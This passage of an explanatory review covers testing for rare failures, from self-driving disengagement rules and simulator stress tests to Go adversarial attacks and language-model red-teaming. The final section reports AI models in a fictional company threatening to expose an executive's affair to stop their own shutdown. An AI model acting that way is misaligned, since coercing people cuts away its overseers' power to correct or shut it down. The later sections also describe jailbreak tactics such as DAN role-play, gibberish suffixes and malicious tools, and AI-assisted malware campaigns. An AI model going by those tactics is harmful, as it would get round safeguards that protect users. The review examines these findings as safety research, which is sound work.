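Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the figures to argue that Nuro's technology was not ready for the robotaxi service that Uber planned to launch with it. Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles in 2024. But the same reasoning would make Zoox's cars three times as good as Waymo's, which the examples of Delphi and Cruise give reason to doubt. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Robohub had called disengagements "a messy statistic" in 2019 because different teams reported different things.

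The disengagement reports had also come to cover only a small part of the driving, because companies didn't have to report disengagements in commercial service. Waymo, the only company the Assembly describes as having a deployment permit, had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023.

On 28 April 2026 the DMV announced new rules that dropped disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had asked for the change. They collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. The DMV accepted this argument and adopted a measure the companies had recommended.

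Under that measure, companies testing with a driver must report each month every time the driver took over because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. Companies testing without a driver must report when a car becomes immobilised. Both must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies will have to supply more data on collisions and mileage.

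In the version of the new rules that the DMV outlined in February, companies would report system failures and immobilised cars in commercial service as well as in testing. This would make a company's records from before and after release comparable, which disengagement reports never did.

But the rules also exclude many of the events that were most informative in Waymo's data. In 10 of the 14 simulated angled collisions, the Waymo car was going straight at or below the speed limit when another driver failed to give way. Such a collision can happen without any malfunction in the car. In that case, a test driver who takes over to avoid it has no system failure to report, and if the driver brakes before the car does, there may be no automated braking to report either. The old reports were too inconsistent to show which of these takeovers prevented a crash. Under the new rules, there will be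 no public record of many of them unless a company chooses to publish its simulations, as Waymo did in 2020.

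## Failures found by search in simulators

In a simulator, no test driver has to intervene, so engineers can let a car crash as many times as they want. Researchers also know exactly how likely each situation is in ordinary simulated driving, so they can compare the failures a search finds with those that occur in that driving. They need a physical car to find out whether any of these failures would also happen outside the simulator.

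### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested reinforcement-learning agents on two tasks. In one, the agent drove a simulated racing car around randomly generated tracks, and an episode (one attempt at the task) was a failure if the car hit a wall. In the other, the agent controlled a simulated human body that started in a random standing pose, and an episode was a failure if the body fell over.

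The typical humanoid agent trained for nearly 300,000 episodes and afterwards fell about once in 110,000 episodes. In a test of 10,000 random episodes, there would be a 91% chance of no falls. Even a test as long as training would have no falls about one time in 15.

Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition (the shape of the track or the pose of the body), the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent. They then trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, stage of training and noise.

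The search for a failure of the finished agent drew a random batch of starting conditions, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. Predicted probabilities that are far too high or too low don't harm the search, as long as they rank the starting conditions well.

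Uesato and colleagues also estimated how often the agent failed in ordinary operation. They kept each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. They would keep a pose with a predicted one-in-four chance of a fall half the time, and a pose with a predicted chance of one in 10,000 once in 100 times. Importance weighting corrects for this selection by counting a fall from the second pose 50 times as much as a fall from the first. They prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is right and the same starting condition can lead to either failure or success.

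| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, testing at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, testing at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median of five agents. The last two rows give the number of episodes after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate. On the humanoid task, the guided search found a failure in about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing needed 77 hours.

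Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they worked in simulation, where they measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Nobody could run that many trials with a real car or robot, so a predictor that badly underestimated the risk of one kind of failure could make the estimate too low without anyone noticing.

The method also requires the finished agent to fail in much the same situations as its weaker versions. It did in both tasks, but Uesato and colleagues accept that the predictor would not be enough if the finished agent's failures looked nothing like the earlier ones. The method would work less well for an agent that began to fail in a new way late in training, perhaps as it learned a new skill.

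### Why old failures stopped working

A simpler search retries the situations in which the agent failed during training, most recent first. On the humanoid task, this typically found a fall within 10,000 episodes, about 11 times faster than random testing. For one of the five agents, none of these situations caused a fall. The researchers then switched to random testing and needed about 220,000 episodes in total, more than random testing alone needed for any of the five.

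On the driving task, the list of recorded tracks didn't help find the finished agent's failures. Training the agent on tracks with sharper turns than it would meet in the test had cut its failure rate about twentyfold. Fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could have come from the ordinary distribution, and the finished agent didn't crash on any of them.

In these cases the agent had learned to handle the particular situations on the list but still had the underlying weakness, so the list was out of date, like a software company's test log after repairs. The predictor learned from the same training records, but it found new failures within a few dozen episodes because it could identify new tracks and poses that resembled the old ones. A log of repaired failures may therefore be a good guide to where to look for new ones, even if it is worthless as a forecast.

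Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Selecting with the weighted method yielded a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected with random testing. Choosing the most recent version would also have been a mistake, because reliability rose and fell during training.

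In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which agents with human-level average scores would fail. The agents saw each maze from a first-person view. By adjusting the layout, the search found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, also failed in these mazes.

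Failures that carry over in this way are more plausibly caused by a gap in the training mazes than by a quirk of one network, since any agent trained on similar mazes would share the gap. Similarly, agents trained on Atari games often do far worse on simplified versions of those games, which people find no harder. If a maze generator rarely produces simple layouts, those layouts barely affect an agent's average score, although a customer might well start with one. So a failure can be rare under the distribution the programmers specified but common in use.

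### The most probable route to a failure

A search that can change the surroundings in any way will find failures that no designer could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Its method therefore searches for the most likely failure.

A second reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, controls everything in the simulator that would otherwise be random, such as gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians. At each step t it chooses a disturbance x_t, and a model of the surroundings gives the probability p(x_t | s_t) of that disturbance in the current state s_t. The adversary tries to maximise

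p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … , on condition that the sequence ends in a failure.

The adversary receives a fixed reward for causing a failure, in this case a collision. If the episode ends without one, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance. At every earlier step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the adversary can cause a collision, it can raise its score only by causing one through a more probable sequence of disturbances.

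Lee and colleagues searched for failures in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects approaching aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres from a statistical model built from radar records of American airspace. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

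The 18% does not indicate the risk in flight. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about one in 5,700. Several of the 18 also depended on very rare pilot behaviour. In some, a pilot flew opposite to the instruction for a few seconds before obeying it. In others, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues thought these sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because a real pilot would have received an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator left out.

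The encounters with three aircraft were more artificial, since all three started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. But these encounters exposed a real design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The system then instructed all three to follow the same climb rate, which left them converging at similar heights. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The fault was in the coordination rule and didn't depend on the exact formation, which nobody expects to see in real flight.

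Lee and colleagues also used the search to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran the two systems side by side on 2,700 starting encounters, looking for sequences in which only one failed. They found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and, in a second search, 39 in which only TCAS failed. Studies that sampled encounters at random also favoured ACAS X, which had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions. The search therefore ranked the systems correctly, though little can be concluded from the ratio of 28 to 39, because the 28 sequences came from only ten starting encounters.

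For cars, the model of the surroundings is often much cruder. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They assumed that, whatever the car does, pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, with random variations. The car's driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so the search found collisions by sending people quickly off the kerb. The flaw was real, and children do run into roads. But the collisions' probabilities came from assumptions that Koren and colleagues chose partly to get the pedestrians across the street. They note that real behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether the person is paying attention.

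Lee and colleagues also assume that each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, apart from anything the simulator's state records. This can make a failure look much rarer than it is. If a simulated pedestrian has a 10% chance each second of ignoring an approaching car, the chance of ignoring it for six seconds in a row is one in a million. But if one real pedestrian in a hundred is absorbed in a phone and ignores every car, the true chance is about one in a hundred.

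Even with a perfect model, the most probable sequence may belong to an uncommon kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million. The search will return the first, although the second is ten times as common. Adaptive stress testing can find a plausible accident, but ranking kinds of accident by how common they are requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways each can happen.

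### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues tried to estimate an autonomous car's overall crash rate. They used a simulator whose cars drive as people do, with probabilities fitted to large records of driving in Michigan. Because crashes are extremely rare in this simulated traffic, they trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

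Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because nearly all driving is uneventful. At most moments, nothing the surrounding cars could do would noticeably change the chance of a crash in the next second. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In a trial where the network controlled the eight nearest cars and was trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with the full data. In one crash, three cars together boxed in the car under test, which few commuters will ever experience.

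To estimate the crash rate, they restricted the network to controlling the probability that the most threatening car would misbehave. The other cars drove naturally. Importance weighting then corrected the crash rate for the added danger. Because the network interfered at only a few moments, the mismatch with natural traffic didn't build up over a long drive, as it would have if every car had driven strangely all the time.

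On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed on about 3.2 of every 1,000 drives of 400 metres in the dangerous traffic. In natural traffic it crashed on about 1.6 of every 10 million, so the unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the overall crash rate matched the rate in natural traffic. The rates for different types of crash and the distribution of speeds at impact also matched, within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives in the dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The dangerous traffic reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of between about 900 and 2,300 on simulated highways with different widths and drive lengths, and by a factor of 2,370 at a simulated German roundabout.

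This is good evidence that an engineer can search hard for crashes and still recover the mix of crash types that would occur in ordinary driving. The overall comparison is more reliable than the comparison by type, because natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, too few to measure the rarer types with any accuracy.

One failed attempt by Feng and colleagues shows how an automated search can mislead. When the network learned only from drives it had controlled itself, the crash rate in the test rose as training continued, but the weighted estimate came out too low because a network that never tries a manoeuvre can't learn that it leads to crashes. They add that training may also favour leaving out the crashes that are hardest to estimate. They fixed the problem by collecting the training data under a constant rule that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

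They use "unbiased" to mean that the weighted estimate has the same expected value as one from their natural-traffic model. The estimate is unbiased for real roads only if that model is accurate, including about how drivers behave in the seconds before a crash, for which there are the fewest records. They modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road and left weather and other conditions for later work.

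Feng and colleagues also tested a physical car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual traffic on two tracks in Michigan. Estimating its crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, when it would have taken more than 20 million on each in natural traffic. But they had simplified the traffic model to make the experiment manageable, so the crash rates don't describe Michigan's roads. The driving software also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so it could not fail by overlooking one, although perception errors were the largest single cause of the disengagements that Banerjee and colleagues classified.

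### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

Most studies of complete self-driving systems use simulators because physical tests cost so much, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a real track in California to see whether the results would hold. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

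In the scenario, a car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitating partway. The car ran Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Versions of the scenario differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The simulator, which reproduced the track in detail, ran 1,294 versions, of which 2% were unsafe.

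Fremont and colleagues chose seven versions and ran each several times on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs that the simulator had predicted would be unsafe, five (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the runs it had predicted would be safe, 93.3% were safe. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing which tests to run, although all eight unsafe predictions came from two versions. It had also found other unsafe versions, in which the pedestrian started later, but Fremont and colleagues left them out because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

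The two percentages don't show that the simulator finds most of the dangerous situations, because 98% of the versions were safe in simulation. If the other 2% are unsafe on the track 62.5% of the time, they contribute 1.25 unsafe runs per 100. The 98% would contribute as many if they were unsafe on the track 1.3% of the time, and five safe runs of clearly safe versions can't rule that out. A developer who tested only the simulated failures on the track could therefore miss most of the situations that are unsafe there, even if most of the simulated failures were confirmed.

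The same test often gave different results. In five runs of one version, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of the variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues measured the timing on the track, put it into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, though by only about a metre on average. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator modelled the effect of a slight slope inaccurately. Repeated simulations also differed, because Apollo did not always respond to the same situation in the same way.

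The causes also varied. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, the same version detected her but kept switching between giving way and going first. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. An engineer who traced the simulated failure to one cause and fixed it might have left the others in place.

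Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella made a similar comparison in *Mind the Gap!* (2022), using a small-scale physical car and a virtual copy of it. They found that even a faithful copy differed from the physical car enough to undermine tests done only in simulation. But some kinds of test gave the same outcome in both, and for others the driving software's uncertainty in the simulator helped to predict what the physical car would do. A developer could therefore use a limited number of physical tests to learn which simulated results to trust.

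### A losing pattern in Go

In a game such as Go, the simulator is identical to the real environment because the program plays on the same board in testing and in use. The only remaining uncertainty is what opponents will do.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than people and learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never played.

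Strong players don't normally play like this, and KataGo had hardly met such positions in its games against itself, so the failure had little relevance to ordinary play. But people could understand the trick and use it. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had worked on the research, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

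Weighting by past games could not have predicted this, because the search changed how people played, just as the thief's discovery made altered bank cards more common. People can repeat this failure because they can remember to build a ring, whereas a failure that depends on thousands of precisely timed inputs may never occur outside the laboratory.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The others were training KataGo against a succession of new attackers and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to handle many examples of the attack without learning to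 judge such groups correctly.

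## Language models: red-team findings and misuse seen in the wild

Users can repeat a tester's attack on a chatbot, as Pelrine repeated the ring attack on KataGo. How many do so, and for what purpose, depends on the users. Researchers can compare testers' attacks with real use by studying attacks posted online, conversation logs, news stories about misuse, and developers' reports on banned accounts.

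### What paid testers tried in 2022

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produced an early and unusually large collection of red-team attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack chatbots that came in three sizes and had various safety measures. The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose their own. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successful.

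Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks by the kind of harm the worker was trying to produce. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Attacks involving self-harm, child abuse or terrorism were less common.

These proportions depend heavily on how Anthropic organised the work. The instructions asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" replies, which invites insults. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Because most workers earned a fixed fee for every five conversations, some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word, starting with a given letter, for some group. Almost half of the attacks were on a single model, because Anthropic needed that model's replies as training data. The number of successes is also uncertain, because when three reviewers reread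 each of the 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was poor (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

Ganguli and colleagues also point out gaps in the collection. They saw no attack that asked for a harmful program, although the models' training data included some Python code. In informal testing, they had also found that a model trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but none of the crowdworkers' attacks used this trick.

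### What users tried

The best-known early attack on ChatGPT used role-play. Users told the chatbot to become DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with no rules. Prompts designed to get a model past its safety training are called jailbreaks. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023.

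Most of the people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker needs. By that measure, publishing a jailbreak makes a model less secure, because anyone can then copy and paste a prompt that took one enthusiast months to write.

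Shen and colleagues tried 55 of the prompts on an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, and 37 of them got an answer to a forbidden question more than 80% of the time. On a version that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. As with KataGo, the fix worked against known examples of the attack but left much of the weakness in place.

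This collection is evidence of how users got past safeguards but not of what they wanted to know, because Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the forbidden questions, 30 for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They also did not count how often people used each prompt. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks, so the most effective ones may be underrepresented.

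Conversation logs come closer to a record of use. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which together hold almost 1.6 million conversations. The researchers took single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with only light safety training. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, such as fictional framing or coded language. The researchers did the same for other collections.

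| Source of the prompts | Number of prompts | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Users in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.5 |
| Users in WildChat | 8,981 | 6.9 |
| Jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected | 666 | 6.6 |
| Three automated attack methods | about 400 each | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Public safety-training data from Anthropic | 500 | 1.8 |

Anthropic published the crowdworkers' attacks in the same repository as the data in the table's bottom row. The table suggests that users trying to get round a model's safeguards wrote much more elaborate prompts than paid testers did, and that jailbreaks on forums are about as elaborate as those in private conversations. However, the filter had removed users' simplest requests, which exaggerates the gap between users and testers. The prompts that passed the filter came from only about 1% of the conversations.

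After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 5,688 distinct tactics from the two logs. Some were new to the research literature, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material or disguising it as a joke. The sample from Anthropic's data contained 66 tactics, but it had only 500 prompts, compared with 16,854 from the logs, so it would have contained fewer tactics even if the people writing the prompts were equally inventive.

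Testers also produce attacks that users don't. One automated method, GCG, adjusts a string of characters until the model starts to comply, and the result is often gibberish. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared attacks by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. GCG's successful attacks on one model had a perplexity of about 4,000, versus about 9 for attacks that a language model wrote using tactics from the logs. Nobody would type the gibberish spontaneously, but people could copy and paste it.

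The tactics found in users' logs were most helpful for finding a variety of weaknesses, even in a model that testers could already break. With them, an automated attacker broke GPT-4's safeguards on 80% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for PAIR, an established method that refines its prompts by trial and error. The researchers also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five different attacks on the same request within 30 tries. Averaged over those five targets, the success rate was 60% with the users' tactics and 45% with PAIR.

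People who contribute to public logs may not be typical users. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot, and LMSYS's users visited a site for trying out different models. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid both services. Both logs probably also overrepresent people who enjoy testing a model's limits.

### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

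News reports from the same period describe a different problem, in which people mostly misuse a system's existing capabilities instead of attacking the system itself. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, and nearly nine out of ten were of this kind. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with a synthetic voice or video. Most cases required little technical skill.

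The most common goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%), and scams and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for 6% and hate for less than 1%. The hate figure is a poor comparison with the 2022 red-teaming, where hate speech was one of the crowdworkers' favourite subjects. Marchal and colleagues counted only deliberate misuse, which excludes bigoted answers to innocent questions, and the crowdworkers had been told to elicit offensive text. Also, only about 30% of the tactics in the news cases involved generating text. The rest involved images, audio or video, which Anthropic's 2022 chatbots couldn't produce.

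Nearly all the direct attacks on models that appeared in the news were research. Marchal and colleagues recorded 30 uses of such tactics, and 28 were demonstrations or tests, including all four jailbreaks. The two exceptions were a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures for use as training data and a chatbot that offered uncensored replies.

Shen and colleagues found hundreds of accounts sharing jailbreaks at the time, so jailbreaking was not rare outside laboratories. But a jailbreak seldom makes the news by itself, and a journalist reporting on a faked recording may not know whether its maker had to trick a model to get it. Marchal and colleagues accept that they probably missed some real attacks on models. They also warn that the press may miss covert operations and pay less attention to less noticeable harms.

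Their cases do show that serious harm can occur when a model works as its developer intended. In one, scammers on a video call used generated likenesses of a finance worker's colleagues to persuade the worker to transfer $25 million. A tester who looks only for forbidden output could pass each of those faces and voices, because the same output might be acceptable in a film.

Red-teaming can also exaggerate harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end as soon as the model produces harmful content, so nobody learns whether a person could have used it. Red-team reports also rarely cover what the same person could have done with a web search. A weapon recipe may be a serious failure if it supplies a step an attacker was missing and a trivial one if it repeats an encyclopedia article, but testers could log both as the same kind of failure.

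### Developers' threat reports

Developers can see what people ask their models to do, which journalists usually can't. Developers' recent reports still contain plenty of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues described. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) consists mainly of case studies of scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI found that the people behind them typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

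Some operations also used several companies' models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an influence operation that probably came from Russia used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A tester who examined any one of the models alone would have seen only part of the operation, and perhaps nothing objectionable.

The record has changed much more for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had been used to develop malicious software with Claude, a subject missing from the 2022 crowdworkers' attacks. The sample can't show how common malware is among all misuse, because it included only cyber cases with enough detail to classify. But it shows that a category of misuse can go from absent in a large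 red-team collection to routine in actual use within a few years, as models become good enough to make it worthwhile.

Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs on the user's computer. Tests of a chatbot's replies would not reproduce that setting.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers were asking for more dangerous help, such as support inside a network they had already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

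They classified the attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. All 13,873 observations fitted a technique in the catalogue, but the techniques didn't show which attackers were most dangerous. An espionage group that Anthropic had disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score, although its 30 techniques looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself, and the catalogue had no entry for this. Red-team tests of every technique in the catalogue would therefore cover every category of action recorded in these attacks, but could still miss what made this group so effective.

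Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has spread to every class of cyberattacker the company investigated, including individuals. It describes people with limited resources attacking many victims in ways that would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. Marchal and colleagues' finding that misusers need little expertise therefore still holds for many attackers, but their attacks can now be sophisticated.

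The 2026 report doesn't show how often such misuse happens, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new and states that they "aren't typical misuse". Threat reports also record only what someone detected. According to Anthropic's page on its *Threat Intelligence* team, it learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no such record of their activity. Anthropic also updated its automatic detectors to catch more of the high-risk behaviour that Guru and colleagues identified, so later reports will probably contain more of it even if attackers don't change.

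### Where testers spend their effort

Automated red-teaming can make the mix of failures found in testing even less like the mix that occurs in use, because the program learns where a model is weak. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that works this way. One language model writes a test, the target model responds, and a third model judges the response. The system uses the result to choose what to test next.

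After a first pass through all the risk categories, it usually chooses with a method called Thompson sampling. If a category has produced f failures in n tests, the program draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which represents the plausible failure rates given those results. It does this for every category and tests the one with the highest number. Suppose there are only two categories, and one has failed in six of ten tests and the other in one of ten. The program will choose the first category about 99% of the time. Categories with few tests still get a chance, because their plausible failure rates cover a wide range.

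This is a sensible way to find many failures on a limited budget, but the number of tests in a category then reflects how easily the model failed there. In tests of AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions), malicious tools often misled the agents, so the system used more of its remaining budget on variants of that attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that a category's share of the tests "is not an estimate of real-world prevalence". They also describe the overall failure rate as a result of the search, not a forecast for deployment.

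Another of their experiments shows that the measured failure rate depends heavily on which model does the testing. They kept the target model and starting cases the same and tried the same seven models as tester and as judge, in all 49 combinations. The failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. The choice of tester accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for about 6%. When they sent the starting prompts unchanged, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. A company that switched to a better automated tester could therefore see its product's measured failure rate multiply even though the product hadn't changed.

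Developers sometimes want a test set that differs from the existing record. *StepSafe* (2026) added 512 red-teamed failures to a collection of unsafe behaviour by agents, concentrating on kinds that the recorded agents had rarely committed. The share of faults in how agents reported their work grew 7.9 times, while the share of violations prompted by a user's request fell. These additions give a program learning to recognise unsafe behaviour more examples of rare failures. The enlarged collection doesn't show how agents usually fail, and even the original recordings would show this only if those agents had been doing real work.

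### Checking test categories against incidents

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, can omit an entire kind of harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the mismatch between the people a test's designers had in mind and those who use the system. Running the benchmark more efficiently can't reveal the gap, because it tests only for the harms already on its list. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives one reason to expect such gaps: institutions in rich Western countries create most red-teaming datasets. A dataset with no prompts about the lives of migrants or teenagers will not show how a model fails them.

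Some researchers now use records of harm to classify AI risks and design tests. Kong (2026) notes in *Child Safety in Generative AI* that many lists of AI risks come from regulations or theory and may not capture how deployed systems fail. Several recent projects have instead built their categories from databases of reported incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database for AI agent failures. Its maintainers base new tests on the incidents and check whether their existing tests cover the way each failure happened.

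Comparing tests with incident databases can reveal missing tests, but it can't show how common each kind of failure is. The databases draw largely on public reports, so they overrepresent conspicuous harm, as the press does. Even tests that cover every category of harm may include too few cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough to assess frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

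### Blackmail in a fictional company

Red-team findings are hardest to compare with real use when a model seems to turn against the people it works for. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), in which Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

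Lynch and colleagues wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. They also acknowledged that the scenario left the model few options besides failing or causing harm, and that it placed the important facts unnaturally close together. A model trained on many stories might treat the affair as a clue it was supposed to use.

Critics think such problems change what the results mean. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and were too quick to infer humanlike motives. On this view, a model that writes a blackmail email in an artificial story may only be completing the story.

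The case for taking the result seriously is that models from competing companies resorted to blackmail without being told to. Developers also want to discover such behaviour before an agent has access to a real executive's email. The objection that the scenario resembles a story is weaker than it looks, because an agent that sends a real threat for that reason still does harm. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude also blackmailed more often when it wrote that it believed the situation was real.

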